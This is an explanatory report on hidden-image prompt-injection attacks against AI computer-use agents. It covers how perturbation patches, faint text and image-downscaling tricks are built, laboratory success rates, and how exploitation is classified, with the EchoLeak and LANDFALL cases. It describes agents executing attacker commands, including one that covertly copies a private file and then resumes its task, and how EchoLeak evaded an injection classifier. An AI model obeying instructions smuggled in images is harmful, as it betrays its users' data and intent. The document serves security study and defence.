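# Hidden-image attacks on AI agents: what has been shown in the laboratory and what has happened outside it

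## What is a hidden-image attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, typing, sending messages or running commands, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Many agents use a computer by processing pictures of its screen. A hidden-image attack exploits this by altering a picture so that it still looks ordinary to a person but steers the agent towards something its user never asked for. Researchers have built such images many times, using several methods. It is still unclear whether anyone has used one against a real victim, and how far the laboratory results apply to the agents that people now run.

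The idea reached a wide readership in September 2025. Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* opened with an invented scene in which someone downloads a free Taylor Swift wallpaper and asks an agent to tidy an inbox, but the agent opens a browser and downloads a file, and the screen goes dark. PetaPixel's *Seemingly Harmless Photos Could Be Used to Hack AI Agents* (2025) repeated the warning for photographers. Both articles drew on *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study in which researchers altered parts of a desktop background and a social media post so that test agents produced commands they chose. Scientific American said there were "no known reports of it happening yet" outside experiments.

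The wallpaper contains no code that a computer runs, so the phrase "malicious code" in the magazine's summary line is also misleading.

### From screenshot to action

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for developers who let the company's Claude models operate a desktop, uses the example of a user who wants a picture of a cat saved there. The model cannot touch the machine. It can only produce output in a fixed format, which the developer's software recognises as a request for an action. The work then goes round in a loop:

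1. The software captures the screen as an image. If the user uploads a picture, that file takes the screenshot's place.
2. The software shrinks the image to a size the model accepts. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the figures for one laptop: a capture of 3456×2234 pixels becomes roughly 1372×887, which leaves a little under a sixth of the pixels.
3. In some agents, including those that Aichberger and colleagues attacked, a screen parser marks buttons and other elements with numbered boxes and adds a written list of them.
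4. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and produces text, receives the picture along with the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a record of earlier steps.
5. The VLM writes its output, for instance a left click at a given pair of coordinates.
6. An action parser turns that text into a real click, keystroke or command, and the software carries it out.
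7. The software captures the screen again, and the loop continues until the model requests no further action.

In this attack, the picture can do damage only by changing what the VLM writes at step 5. The agent then carries out the later steps as its developers intended.

### Why a picture can act as an instruction

If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve the application, the model may comply. This is prompt injection, and security researchers call it "indirect" when the instructions arrive in a web page, file or message. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an attack on databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and some databases ran them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which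 guarantee that the database engine never interprets a visitor's entry as a command. A language model has no such guarantee, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence and processes all of it the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to it. Telephone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. David C thinks it's quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

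A vision-language model (VLM) converts an image's pixels into numbers that it processes alongside the words, and nothing in that combined input reliably marks the image as something to look at but never obey. Developers can train a model to resist instructions in images. Anthropic does this, but still warns that such instructions "might override your instructions". Training gives a model a tendency to resist, which holds most of the time for some models and less often for others.

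### Three ways to hide a signal in pixels

Adversarial perturbations are small pixel changes that an attacker computes to make a particular model produce a chosen output. They need not spell out any words. The attacker fixes the text the model should write, uses the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to work out which pixels to nudge and in which direction, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Leaving out the parser's boxes, Aichberger and colleagues look for the change $\delta$ that solves

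$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(p,\ q(s+\delta)),\ y\big)$$

where $s$ is the screenshot, $q$ the resizing, $p$ all the accompanying text, $f$ the model and $y$ the attacker's text. $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model finds $y$ improbable. Two limits apply. The change must stay inside the patch of screen that the attacker controls, and no colour value may move by more than a set amount $\epsilon$.

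This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs the weights of the model inside the agent. In practice, the likely targets are agents built on models whose weights anyone can download. The attacker also needs to know roughly how the agent resizes images and what output format its action parser accepts. Because the image contains no instruction, training a model to ignore instructions in web pages may do little to prevent the attack.

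How visible the change is depends on $\epsilon$. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed patches on web pages that agents visited and allowed pixels to change by up to roughly 32 of 256 brightness levels. A change of that size may well be visible on a plain background.

Faint text is much simpler. The attacker writes an instruction in the picture in a colour so close to the background that people overlook it, but the model, or text-recognition software that processes the picture first, can still read it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib used pale blue text on yellow against an AI browser. This is a black-box attack because the attacker needs to know almost nothing about the target except that it processes images, and can improve the picture by sending versions and reading the replies.

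Attackers face a trade-off between hiding the text and getting the model to follow it. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text placed in photographs could make GPT-4-turbo output a set phrase instead of describing the scene. With one colouring method, lettering 5 brightness levels above its background never succeeded, and lettering 20 levels above it succeeded 19% of the time. The best configuration under stealth constraints succeeded 64% of the time. The model only answered in text and had no tools to misuse.

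The remaining method exploits the shrinking at step 2. Software that shrinks an image computes each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who alters mainly the heavily weighted pixels can make text appear in the small image while the large one still looks harmless. The user sees the original, and the model receives the reduced copy. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how its researchers did this to several products. They did not need the model's weights, but they needed to know how each system resized images. Because software libraries implement the same resizing method differently, they first sent test patterns such as checkerboards through each system to identify the method and implementation it used.

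That knowledge goes out of date as models and tools change. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that one family of models silently downscales screenshots of 1920×1080 and above, while a later model accepts them at full size. With the current tool, each developer's own code resizes the screenshots. The browser also scales pictures on a web page before the agent captures the screen, so the method probably works better with uploaded files than with wallpapers or advertisements.

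Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tried to make the attack work without knowing how the target resizes images. They treated text as hidden if a model did not report it at 512×512 pixels, and counted a success if the model reported it after the image was reduced. They made no claim about whether people would notice the text. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75% at 64×64, an eightfold reduction in width, but only 5.60% at 336×336. The laptop in Anthropic's example shrinks its screen image by a factor of about two and a half. The two settings are not directly comparable, and an attacker who knows the exact resizing method may do better, but the drop suggests that an attacker without that knowledge needs unusually severe shrinking.

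### Attacks that resemble it

Visible text in an image or on a web page can also inject instructions, and reports often mix it with hidden text. Chaikin and Sahib describe both kinds in one article. Besides using the pale blue text, they steered a browser called Fellou with visible writing on a web page. Nagaraja and colleagues also tested neon purple lettering, and two of their twelve prompts succeeded every time. Because that lettering was visible, those results don't show how well hidden text works.

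Hidden page text is easier to confuse with a hidden-image attack because people can't see it, but it sits in the page's code and can reach a model without being turned into an image. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions and gave it to an AI system that read pages through a text extractor. Four reached the model, including white text on a white background and a block hidden by the page's styling. The extractor dropped the other two, an HTML comment and an image's alt text (the written description attached to a picture), though other software could pass alt text along. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, hid a sixth problem in a PDF of an algebra quiz, and two AI assistants solved it. Criminals already use hidden text this way. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in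 Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found live sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The attacks that can affect an agent depend on how it reads the page. *SnapGuard* (2026) covers agents that work only from rendered screenshots. These agents cannot detect pure white text on a white page, though they might detect text that is slightly off-white. An agent that reads only the page's text can pick up the pure white text, but a perturbed photograph cannot affect it.

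Three older techniques also involve image files:

- Malware authors sometimes store code inside an image file. The code does nothing until another program, usually one already on the victim's machine, extracts it and runs it. No AI model has to process the picture.
- A malformed image can trigger a bug in the software that decodes it and let an attacker run code directly. A software update fixes that, and the victim need not use AI at all.
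- An attacker who has already injected instructions by some other route can have a model write an image link whose address contains private data. When the user's software tries to load the picture, it delivers the data to the attacker's server. The image is the way out, and its pixels are irrelevant.

### What has to happen before anyone is harmed

For a hidden image to harm an agent's user, six conditions must all hold.

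1. The image is delivered. The attacker has to get it into a place the agent will visit, such as an advertisement, a social media post, a wallpaper or a document, and the signal has to survive any compression or resizing on the way.
2. An agent sees it. A wallpaper behind an open window does nothing. Aichberger and colleagues assumed that no desktop icon covered their patch and that the altered post came first in the feed. Products differ here as well: Anthropic's command-line agent turns to screen control only when more precise tools will not do, and hides other applications while it works.
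3. The model is susceptible. For a perturbation, this mostly means that the agent runs a model for which the attacker computed it. For text, the model must both make out the words and act on them. When Zhao and colleagues put their images in front of a web agent running Gemini-3-Flash, it reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and took a relevant action in 4.00%, against 2.33% with comparison images.
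4. The output parses. If the model produces the attacker's command in a form that the action parser rejects, nothing happens.
5. The agent has the permission. Trail of Bits extracted a user's calendar data through Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, under a configuration that approved every tool call automatically. A configuration that required approval would have given the user a chance to refuse.
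6. Nothing stops the action. Anthropic runs classifiers over screenshots to flag likely injections, and developers can require a person to confirm consequential steps. It is not obvious that a classifier trained to spot instructions would flag a perturbation that contains none.

Many attacks can fail between these stages. Liu and colleagues measured three points along the chain over 600 cases with open agents. The attacker's text appeared in the model's output in 84.5% of cases, the parser accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer, such as a copied key or a stopped service, followed in 20.3%. They had computed each patch on the target's own model and put it on pages that the agents would visit, so these figures leave out most of the difficulty of meeting the first three conditions.

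## What separates a proof of concept from exploitation in the wild?

Liu and colleagues made the malicious patches and ran the agents exposed to them, so only their own computers were at risk. Security researchers call such a demonstration a proof of concept. They say an attack is happening "in the wild" when someone uses it on people who never agreed to take part. The gap between the two is large, and it helps to divide it into steps.

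### A ladder of evidence

1. Laboratory demonstration: researchers make the attack work on a model or agent that they set up for the purpose. The evidence is a written method, a definition of success and a count of trials. It is stronger if other people can rerun the code.
2. Demonstration on a product: researchers make the attack work on something the public can use, through their own accounts or devices. They need to give the product, the date and the settings, and show what the product did. Confirmation from the vendor helps.
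3. Attempt in the wild: someone other than a researcher puts attack material where real systems may meet it. The evidence is the material itself, a record of where and when it turned up, and some reason to think it isn't a test or a joke. It need not have worked.
4. Confirmed exploitation: the attack affected a real system whose owner had not consented. This takes evidence from the victim's side, such as logs or an infected device, that connects the damage to the attack material.
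5. Widespread exploitation: the attack affected many unrelated victims. There is no agreed threshold, but the evidence has to come from many organisations, because one bad incident can't show how common an attack is.

Aichberger and colleagues demonstrated their wallpaper attack in the laboratory. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on a product by extracting calendar data through Gemini CLI. Zscaler found attempts in the wild on live sites, but these used hidden text aimed at agents rather than images.

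This report classifies an attack by who carried it out and against whom, not by how well it works. An attack that succeeds in 95% of laboratory trials is still a proof of concept until someone tries it outside the laboratory. If a criminal posts an injection, it counts as an attempt in the wild even if no agent ever obeys it.

Attackers can exploit a flaw before research on it is published, so the lack of a published proof of concept doesn't guarantee safety. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 software flaws that the security company VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. Of these, 23.43% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day they received their public catalogue entries.

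### How existing schemes draw the lines

Most schemes for tracking exploitation cover individual flaws, and several require a CVE number, an identifier in a shared catalogue of publicly known flaws. Software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can assign these numbers for products within their agreed scope.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a software flaw is. Version 4.0 also records how far exploitation has progressed. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets out the definitions in *Exploit Maturity*. A flaw is "Unreported" if analysts know of no public exploit code, attempted attacks or tools that make attacks easier. It is "Proof-of-Concept" if exploit code is public but analysts know of no attempts or such tools. It is "Attacked" if someone has reported attacks, successful or not,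 or if such tools exist, even privately, so a flaw can have this label without any known attack.

Earlier versions of CVSS graded how well an exploit worked. "Functional" code worked in most situations where the flaw existed, while proof-of-concept code might need substantial changes by a skilled attacker. Version 4.0 dropped that distinction. It would have been useful for agents because attacks on them vary widely in reliability.

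Many published severity scores don't account for whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The US government's National Vulnerability Database adds severity assessments to CVE records but, as of 2024, did not assess the group of metrics that includes Exploit Maturity. A score of 9.8 out of 10 there means a flaw would be serious if someone exploited it.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a procedure for deciding which flaws to fix first. CERT/CC's *Exploitation* defines SSVC's three states of exploitation. "None" means there is neither evidence of active exploitation nor a public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means exploit code is available in the usual public places, or the method of exploitation is well known. "Active" requires "shared, observable, reliable evidence" that real attackers are using the exploit, along with credible public reporting.

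The previous version of SSVC also put a flaw in the middle state if someone vouched for private evidence of exploitation, or if there was widespread hearsay. The current version dropped both criteria, so a vendor's private assurance that it has seen an attack no longer changes a flaw's state. CERT/CC lists types of weakness that could count as having a well-known method. The list includes SQL injection, the database attack that David C compared with prompt injection, but not prompt injection itself.

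The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in its own guide to SSVC that the exploitation state does not predict anything, and that analysts should time-stamp it because CISA expects it to change. This is good advice for assessing attacks on agents, because developers may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year.

CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which US federal civilian agencies must act on. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for a listing: a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. Active exploitation means that someone executed malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count.

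However, CISA can also list a flaw after a failed attack. It counts running an exploit against a machine that isn't vulnerable, or against a honeypot (a decoy set up to attract attackers), as attempted exploitation. A KEV listing is therefore good evidence that someone has tried a real attack, but it doesn't establish that there was a victim. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that makes KEV status one of four factors in how fast agencies must patch, along with how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them.

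Cyentia Institute's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* defines an Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score as the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. The score changes daily. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* defines exploitation as either network traffic that matches a known attack in an intrusion-detection system or an attack on a honeypot. EPSS therefore predicts whether sensors will detect an attack, not whether the attack will succeed.

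Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version of EPSS in June 2026 that scores all 318,000-plus published CVEs. It scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a measure where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. The forecasts are useful but far from complete. Mell and Spring, in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, A Proposed Metric for Vulnerability Exploitation Probability*, point out that EPSS is known to give some inaccurate values and that lists of known exploited flaws may have gaps.

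MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates techniques instead of individual flaws, and a technique can be rated without a CVE number. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three maturity levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham (2026) describes a filter for sorting the catalogue by these levels.

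Hidden images fall mainly under a technique called LLM Prompt Obfuscation. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in a companion catalogue of defences, explicitly includes malicious instructions in an image's pixels in its definition. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB, a separate site that republishes ATLAS data, listed the technique's level as "demonstrated". It listed the same level for indirect prompt injection, which can arrive through text or multimedia, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*. One of the site's case studies of indirect prompt injection is a February 2026 exercise in which the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent OpenClaw run a malicious script.

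PromptRiskDB shows that the broader entry for prompt injection was already at "realized". That entry also covers direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the model, so its level isn't evidence that anyone has attacked an agent with a picture. The obfuscation entry's level of "demonstrated" may be based more on text than on images, because the entry groups hidden images with tiny lettering, text in the background colour and encoded messages. Trail of Bits' work on products would probably be enough to justify that level for images.

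The table shows roughly where each step of the ladder falls in the four schemes that record the present state of exploitation.

| Step | CVSS 4.0 | SSVC | KEV | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Proof-of-Concept if exploit code is public | Public PoC if exploit code is public | Does not qualify | Feasible |
| Demonstration on a product | Proof-of-Concept if exploit code is public | Public PoC if exploit code is public | Does not qualify | Demonstrated |
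| Attempt in the wild | Attacked | Active, given credible public reports | Qualifies if the other conditions hold | Realized, if the attempt counts as an incident |
| Confirmed exploitation | Attacked | Active, given credible public reports | Qualifies if the other conditions hold | Realized |
| Widespread exploitation | Attacked | Active, given credible public reports | Qualifies if the other conditions hold | Realized |

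None of the four schemes reliably separates an attempted attack from one that harmed someone, or a single victim from thousands. The schemes exist mostly to help organisations decide what to patch, and a failed attack is reason enough to patch. But judging how much harm a threat has done requires both distinctions.

### How many published flaws do attackers ever use?

Attackers exploit only a small share of published software vulnerabilities. Vulcan Cyber, a security company, reports that 13,807 of the 237,687 CVEs published by the end of May 2024 (about 5.8%) had shown exploitation activity at some point. The figure appears to come from the data behind EPSS, in which case it counts vulnerabilities for which sensors detected attacks, whether or not the attacks succeeded. An older estimate in CISA's *BOD 22-01* was under 4%.

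Figures for recent flaws are lower. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. Garrity divided the 495 flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in those months and got 1.4%. Many of the 495 were older, so this is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers used. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It has fallen recently because the number of published CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%.

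Part of the gap between 1% and 5.8% exists because attackers may take up a flaw months or years after its publication, so the recent figures will rise. The rest probably comes from what each count includes. VulnCheck collects reports of exploitation from many organisations, 79 of which were first to report at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. It also runs "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it watches for attacks. The canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's KEV catalogue. A flaw's absence from KEV is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

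Widespread exploitation is rarer still. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited CVEs never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% appeared in more than 10%. According to the study, the label "exploited in the wild" is nearly meaningless without data on timing, volume and prevalence.

These figures are a reason not to assume that a published attack will soon have victims. But they are a poor estimate of the chance that someone will use a hidden image, because they cover all published flaws, including many for which no exploit code exists. The share that attackers exploit is probably higher among flaws that somebody has shown how to exploit. More importantly, a hidden-image attack is a technique that might work on many products, and a technique becomes a real threat as soon as it works well enough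 against one worthwhile target. Attackers have used SQL injection for decades, even though they have probably never exploited most individual SQL injection flaws.

### LANDFALL: picture files used against real phones

In November 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described Android spyware that it named LANDFALL. The spyware came inside malformed picture files in DNG, a format for raw photographs. The files exploited CVE-2025-21042, a flaw in the software that Samsung phones used to decode images, which Samsung had patched in April 2025. Once installed, the spyware could record through the microphone, track the phone's location, and copy photographs, contacts and call logs. The file names suggested that the attackers had sent the pictures over WhatsApp.

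The attack needed no AI model, but it shows what evidence of real use looks like when the weapon is an image file.

Unit 42 found the files on VirusTotal, a public service where people upload suspicious files for scanning, rather than on a victim's phone. The earliest dated from July 2024, about nine months before the patch, so somebody had a working exploit before the flaw was publicly known. That alone could have been a researcher's test, but the files also carried surveillance software built to contact the attackers' servers, which a proof of concept doesn't need. The uploads came from Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco, which suggested targets in the region, and Turkey's national computer emergency team had separately flagged internet addresses connected with the servers as malicious. CISA added the flaw to KEV a few days after Unit 42's report.

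This shows beyond reasonable doubt that LANDFALL was at least an attempt at exploitation in the wild. Whether it counts as confirmed exploitation depends on how strict a standard of proof is applied, because Unit 42 wrote of potential victims and did not publish an examination of an infected phone. Still, it is hard to believe that someone maintained commercial-grade spyware and its servers for months and sent out working exploits without infecting anyone. It is reasonable to call this exploitation, though the infections themselves are inferred.

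### EchoLeak: a serious flaw with no known victims

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed it in June 2025 after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for the model, written as text rather than hidden in an image. The recipient did not have to click on anything. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material, and the model would follow the instructions and leak some of that material through an image link. To make this work, Aim Labs had to evade a classifier meant to catch injections, a filter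 that removed outside links, and restrictions on where images could come from.

Aim Labs showed that the whole chain worked on a product that many companies used, which is much stronger evidence than a laboratory result, but it reported no attacks by anyone else. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw on its own servers, that customers did not need to act, and that none were affected.

That statement deserves some weight, because Microsoft runs the service and is better placed than anyone else to look for signs of abuse. But Microsoft also had an interest in reassuring its customers, and outsiders can't repeat the check. The public evidence shows only that EchoLeak was demonstrated on a product. Its score of 9.3 reflects how bad an attack could have been, and news reports that lead with such a number can leave readers thinking that criminals had stolen something.

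### Where the schemes fit agents badly

EchoLeak had a CVE number and a fix, which made it easy to track. Many ways of misleading an agent have neither.

Part of the trouble is that the schemes treat a system as either vulnerable or not. That works reasonably well for LANDFALL, since a phone either has Samsung's patch or lacks it, but an agent's susceptibility is a rate. The images that Zhao and colleagues showed to a web agent made it act slightly more often than comparison images did, and it is not obvious whether that makes it vulnerable. Liu and colleagues got the intended change in about a fifth of cases, which most people would call a flaw, but no agreed threshold separates the two results. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, an image that fails once may work on the next try. Further training may lower the rate without bringing it to zero, so it is also unclear when an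 agent counts as fixed.

CISA's definition of exploitation requires someone to execute malicious code. An agent that forwards a private file because of instructions hidden in an image may use only its normal software and permissions, so a literal reading would exclude the attack even though the owner never agreed to share the file. CISA could interpret the definition more loosely, and probably would if the harm were serious.

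It is also unclear who would assign a CVE number, and for what. An adversarial perturbation exploits the weights of a model that may be used in dozens of products from different companies. EchoLeak was easier to classify because it depended on particular faults in how Copilot handled links and pictures, which Microsoft could fix. A model's tendency to follow instructions written in a photograph is harder to assign to a product. Without a CVE number, a flaw can't enter KEV, receive an EPSS score or appear in the figures for how often attackers use published flaws.

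KEV does include flaws in AI software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the additions included a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. In attacks on one of these products, the agent-building tool LangFlow, intruders stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to move on to other machines. These were break-ins to servers running AI software, and they don't show that anyone has manipulated a model through its input, let alone through an image.

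The requirement for a clear remedy is also hard to apply. A company that hosts its own model can replace it overnight, and outsiders may have no version number to help them check whether an old attack still works. Users of open-weight models may keep running vulnerable copies for years after the developer releases a better one. CISA accepts removing a product from the network as a remedy, but few organisations would give up an agent because it follows a hidden instruction in one image out of fifty.

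Even if a hidden-image vulnerability had a CVE number, the sensors that supply most of EPSS's evidence might not detect attacks on it. They recognise known patterns in network traffic, but an attacker can compute a new perturbation for every picture and send the result as an ordinary image, so there may be no fixed pattern to recognise.

ATLAS avoids most of these difficulties because it rates each technique only by whether a hostile actor has used it. Its weakness is that its categories are broad. LLM Prompt Obfuscation covers both white text on a white web page and instructions hidden in pixels. One well-documented incident with white text could move the whole category from "demonstrated" to "realized", even if nobody had ever used instructions hidden in pixels on a victim.

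## What have laboratory experiments with altered images shown?

Three studies supply much of the laboratory evidence on adversarial perturbations against agents, and each defined success differently. Aichberger and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the model wrote the attacker's text. Liu and colleagues also checked whether anything on the computer had changed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, counted clicks that a browser carried out. The three studies' main figures range from 20.3% to 100%, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks, because the attackers' goals differed as much as the methods did.

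In their main experiments, all three teams computed each image using the weights of the model they were about to attack.

### One screen or many

Aichberger and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, worked in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment where agents carry out everyday tasks on a Windows computer. Their agents used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 Vision models and a screen parser called OmniParser. The researchers put a patch either in the middle of a wallpaper, where it covered about a seventh of the screen, or in the picture of a post on the social network Bluesky, where it covered slightly less. They designed each patch to make the agent output one of two short programs, one that fills the computer's memory with junk or one that opens a pornographic website.

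The screen parser makes the optimisation harder than it would be for a chatbot. The attacker alters the original screenshot, but the model receives it with the parser's boxes and written list added. If the alteration made the parser draw different boxes, the model would get an input that the attacker hadn't planned for. With the parser included, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(p,\ q(l(s,b)+\delta)),\ y\big)$$

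$$\text{subject to}\quad g(s+\delta)=g(s),\qquad \delta=0\ \text{outside}\ R,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $g$ is the parser, $b$ the boxes it draws, $l$ the step that lays them over the screenshot, and $R$ the part of the screen that the attacker controls, which no box may overlap. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula. Aichberger and colleagues set the limit $\epsilon$ at 25 levels on a scale of 255. They also faded the wallpaper patch towards its corners to make it harder to see.

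They solved this in the small steps described earlier, after each one rounding the pixel values to whole numbers and bringing any that exceeded a limit back within it. The process stopped when the model gave every token of $y$ a probability above 99%. The condition on the parser caused no trouble, because changes this small never put a box inside the patch.

For each setting, the researchers used 12 user requests and 12 screenshots to make the patches, and kept another 12 of each for testing. The new screenshots had desktop icons in different places, or different posts further down the feed. The model then produced five outputs per combination, and only an exact copy of the attacker's text counted as a success. They repeated this at several values of "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

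The table gives the range over both settings and both target programs.

| Patch computed on | Tested on | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | The same pair | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | The same requests and screens | 100% | 90–93% |
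| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, new screens, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

A patch computed on a single screenshot depends on everything else in that screenshot, so its success rate fell to zero when the icons moved, even though the patch itself had not changed. An attacker doesn't know exactly what a stranger's screen looks like, so a patch of this kind is nearly useless outside the laboratory.

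Optimising over many screens fixed that, because the changes to the image then had to work whatever surrounded them. This raised the number of optimisation steps from 600 to about 20,000 for a wallpaper, and from 3,000 to 28,000 for a post. The extra computing isn't much of an obstacle, since the team ran everything on one machine with eight data-centre graphics processors, which anyone can rent.

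An agent may well encounter a patch partway through a task, when its record of earlier steps has already changed the text sent to the model. Aichberger and colleagues tested this by asking an agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky and showing it the patched post only after it had opened a browser and found the site. With new feeds and a temperature of 0, the memory-filling program appeared in 67% of outputs and the website program in 42%. The same patches had scored 100% when the agent started from that screen, so the high figures in the table probably overstate how often a patch would work on an agent partway through a task.

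A single wallpaper patch made for three Llama models produced the attacker's text at least 91% of the time on each of them, but never on a fourth Llama model that was not used to make it.

The new screens always had the same wallpaper, with the patch in the same place and at the same size, and the altered post always came first in the feed. The experiments show that a patch can still work when other parts of the screen change, but they do not show whether it works when the patch itself moves.

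### From the model's text to a changed computer

Aichberger and colleagues reasoned that once the model writes the attacker's program, the agent's software will run it. This is fairly plausible because the target text was a complete program in the format the agent accepts, and they counted even one stray word as a failure. But a program that has to open a window, click in it and type something can still go wrong if the window opens slowly or another one is in front. Their success rates measure only whether the model wrote the target text, so they don't show how often this would happen.

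In AgentHijack, a study from September 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private key, adding an unauthorised line to a configuration file, or stopping a network service. They combined these with two web pages and four harmless user tasks to make 120 cases, and ran each case once on each of five open models. For the final stage, a script checked the virtual machine afterwards for the intended change.

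The overall rates for these 600 cases were 84.5% for the attacker's text, 47.0% for an accepted action and 20.3% for the real effect, but these averages combine very different patterns.

| Model | Attacker's text appeared | Parser accepted the action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
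| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the attacker's text in all 120 cases. The parser accepted a malicious action in 30 of them, but none had the intended effect. The model would therefore rank as the most vulnerable of the five by its output, but the safest by what happened to the computer. In live runs, it clicked in the wrong places, repeated itself and drifted off task.

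That zero offers limited reassurance, since the attack seems to have failed largely because the agent was bad at operating a computer, a weakness developers are working hard to fix. On the other hand, attacks on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded far less often than attacks on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, so a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to attack. The team computed patches separately for each model, and some of the difference may be due to how well each optimisation went.

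Among the remaining models, Aguvis-7B often garbled the command or surrounded it with explanation. EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting, and only 8 of the 60 actions that its parser accepted took effect. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes, and without it the overall full-success rate would be about 11%.

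The three columns aren't strictly nested. Liu and colleagues measured the first offline, by giving the model patched screenshots directly, and the other two in live runs, where the patch reached the model through a web browser. Rendering, cropping and compression along the way can spoil a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. So part of the fall from 84.5% to 47.0% occurs because the model never wrote the attacker's text in some live runs, rather than because the parser rejected it. The fall from 47.0% to 20.3% is easier to interpret, because both figures come from the same runs. Of 282 accepted actions, 122 (43%) had the intended effect. The others failed because the wrong window was active, the command was incomplete, the steps came in the wrong order, or the system's state blocked them.

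All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the window where people type commands. This helped the attacker, because running a malicious command was only a small departure from the task. An agent comparing hotel prices would have no such reason to open a terminal, so the success rate might well be lower.

In one successful attack, the user had asked the agent for help installing a program called tmux. The agent opened the terminal, copied the target file to a place the attacker had chosen, and then went back to the installation. A user who checked only whether tmux had been installed would not have noticed anything wrong.

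### Why one attack survived a changed page

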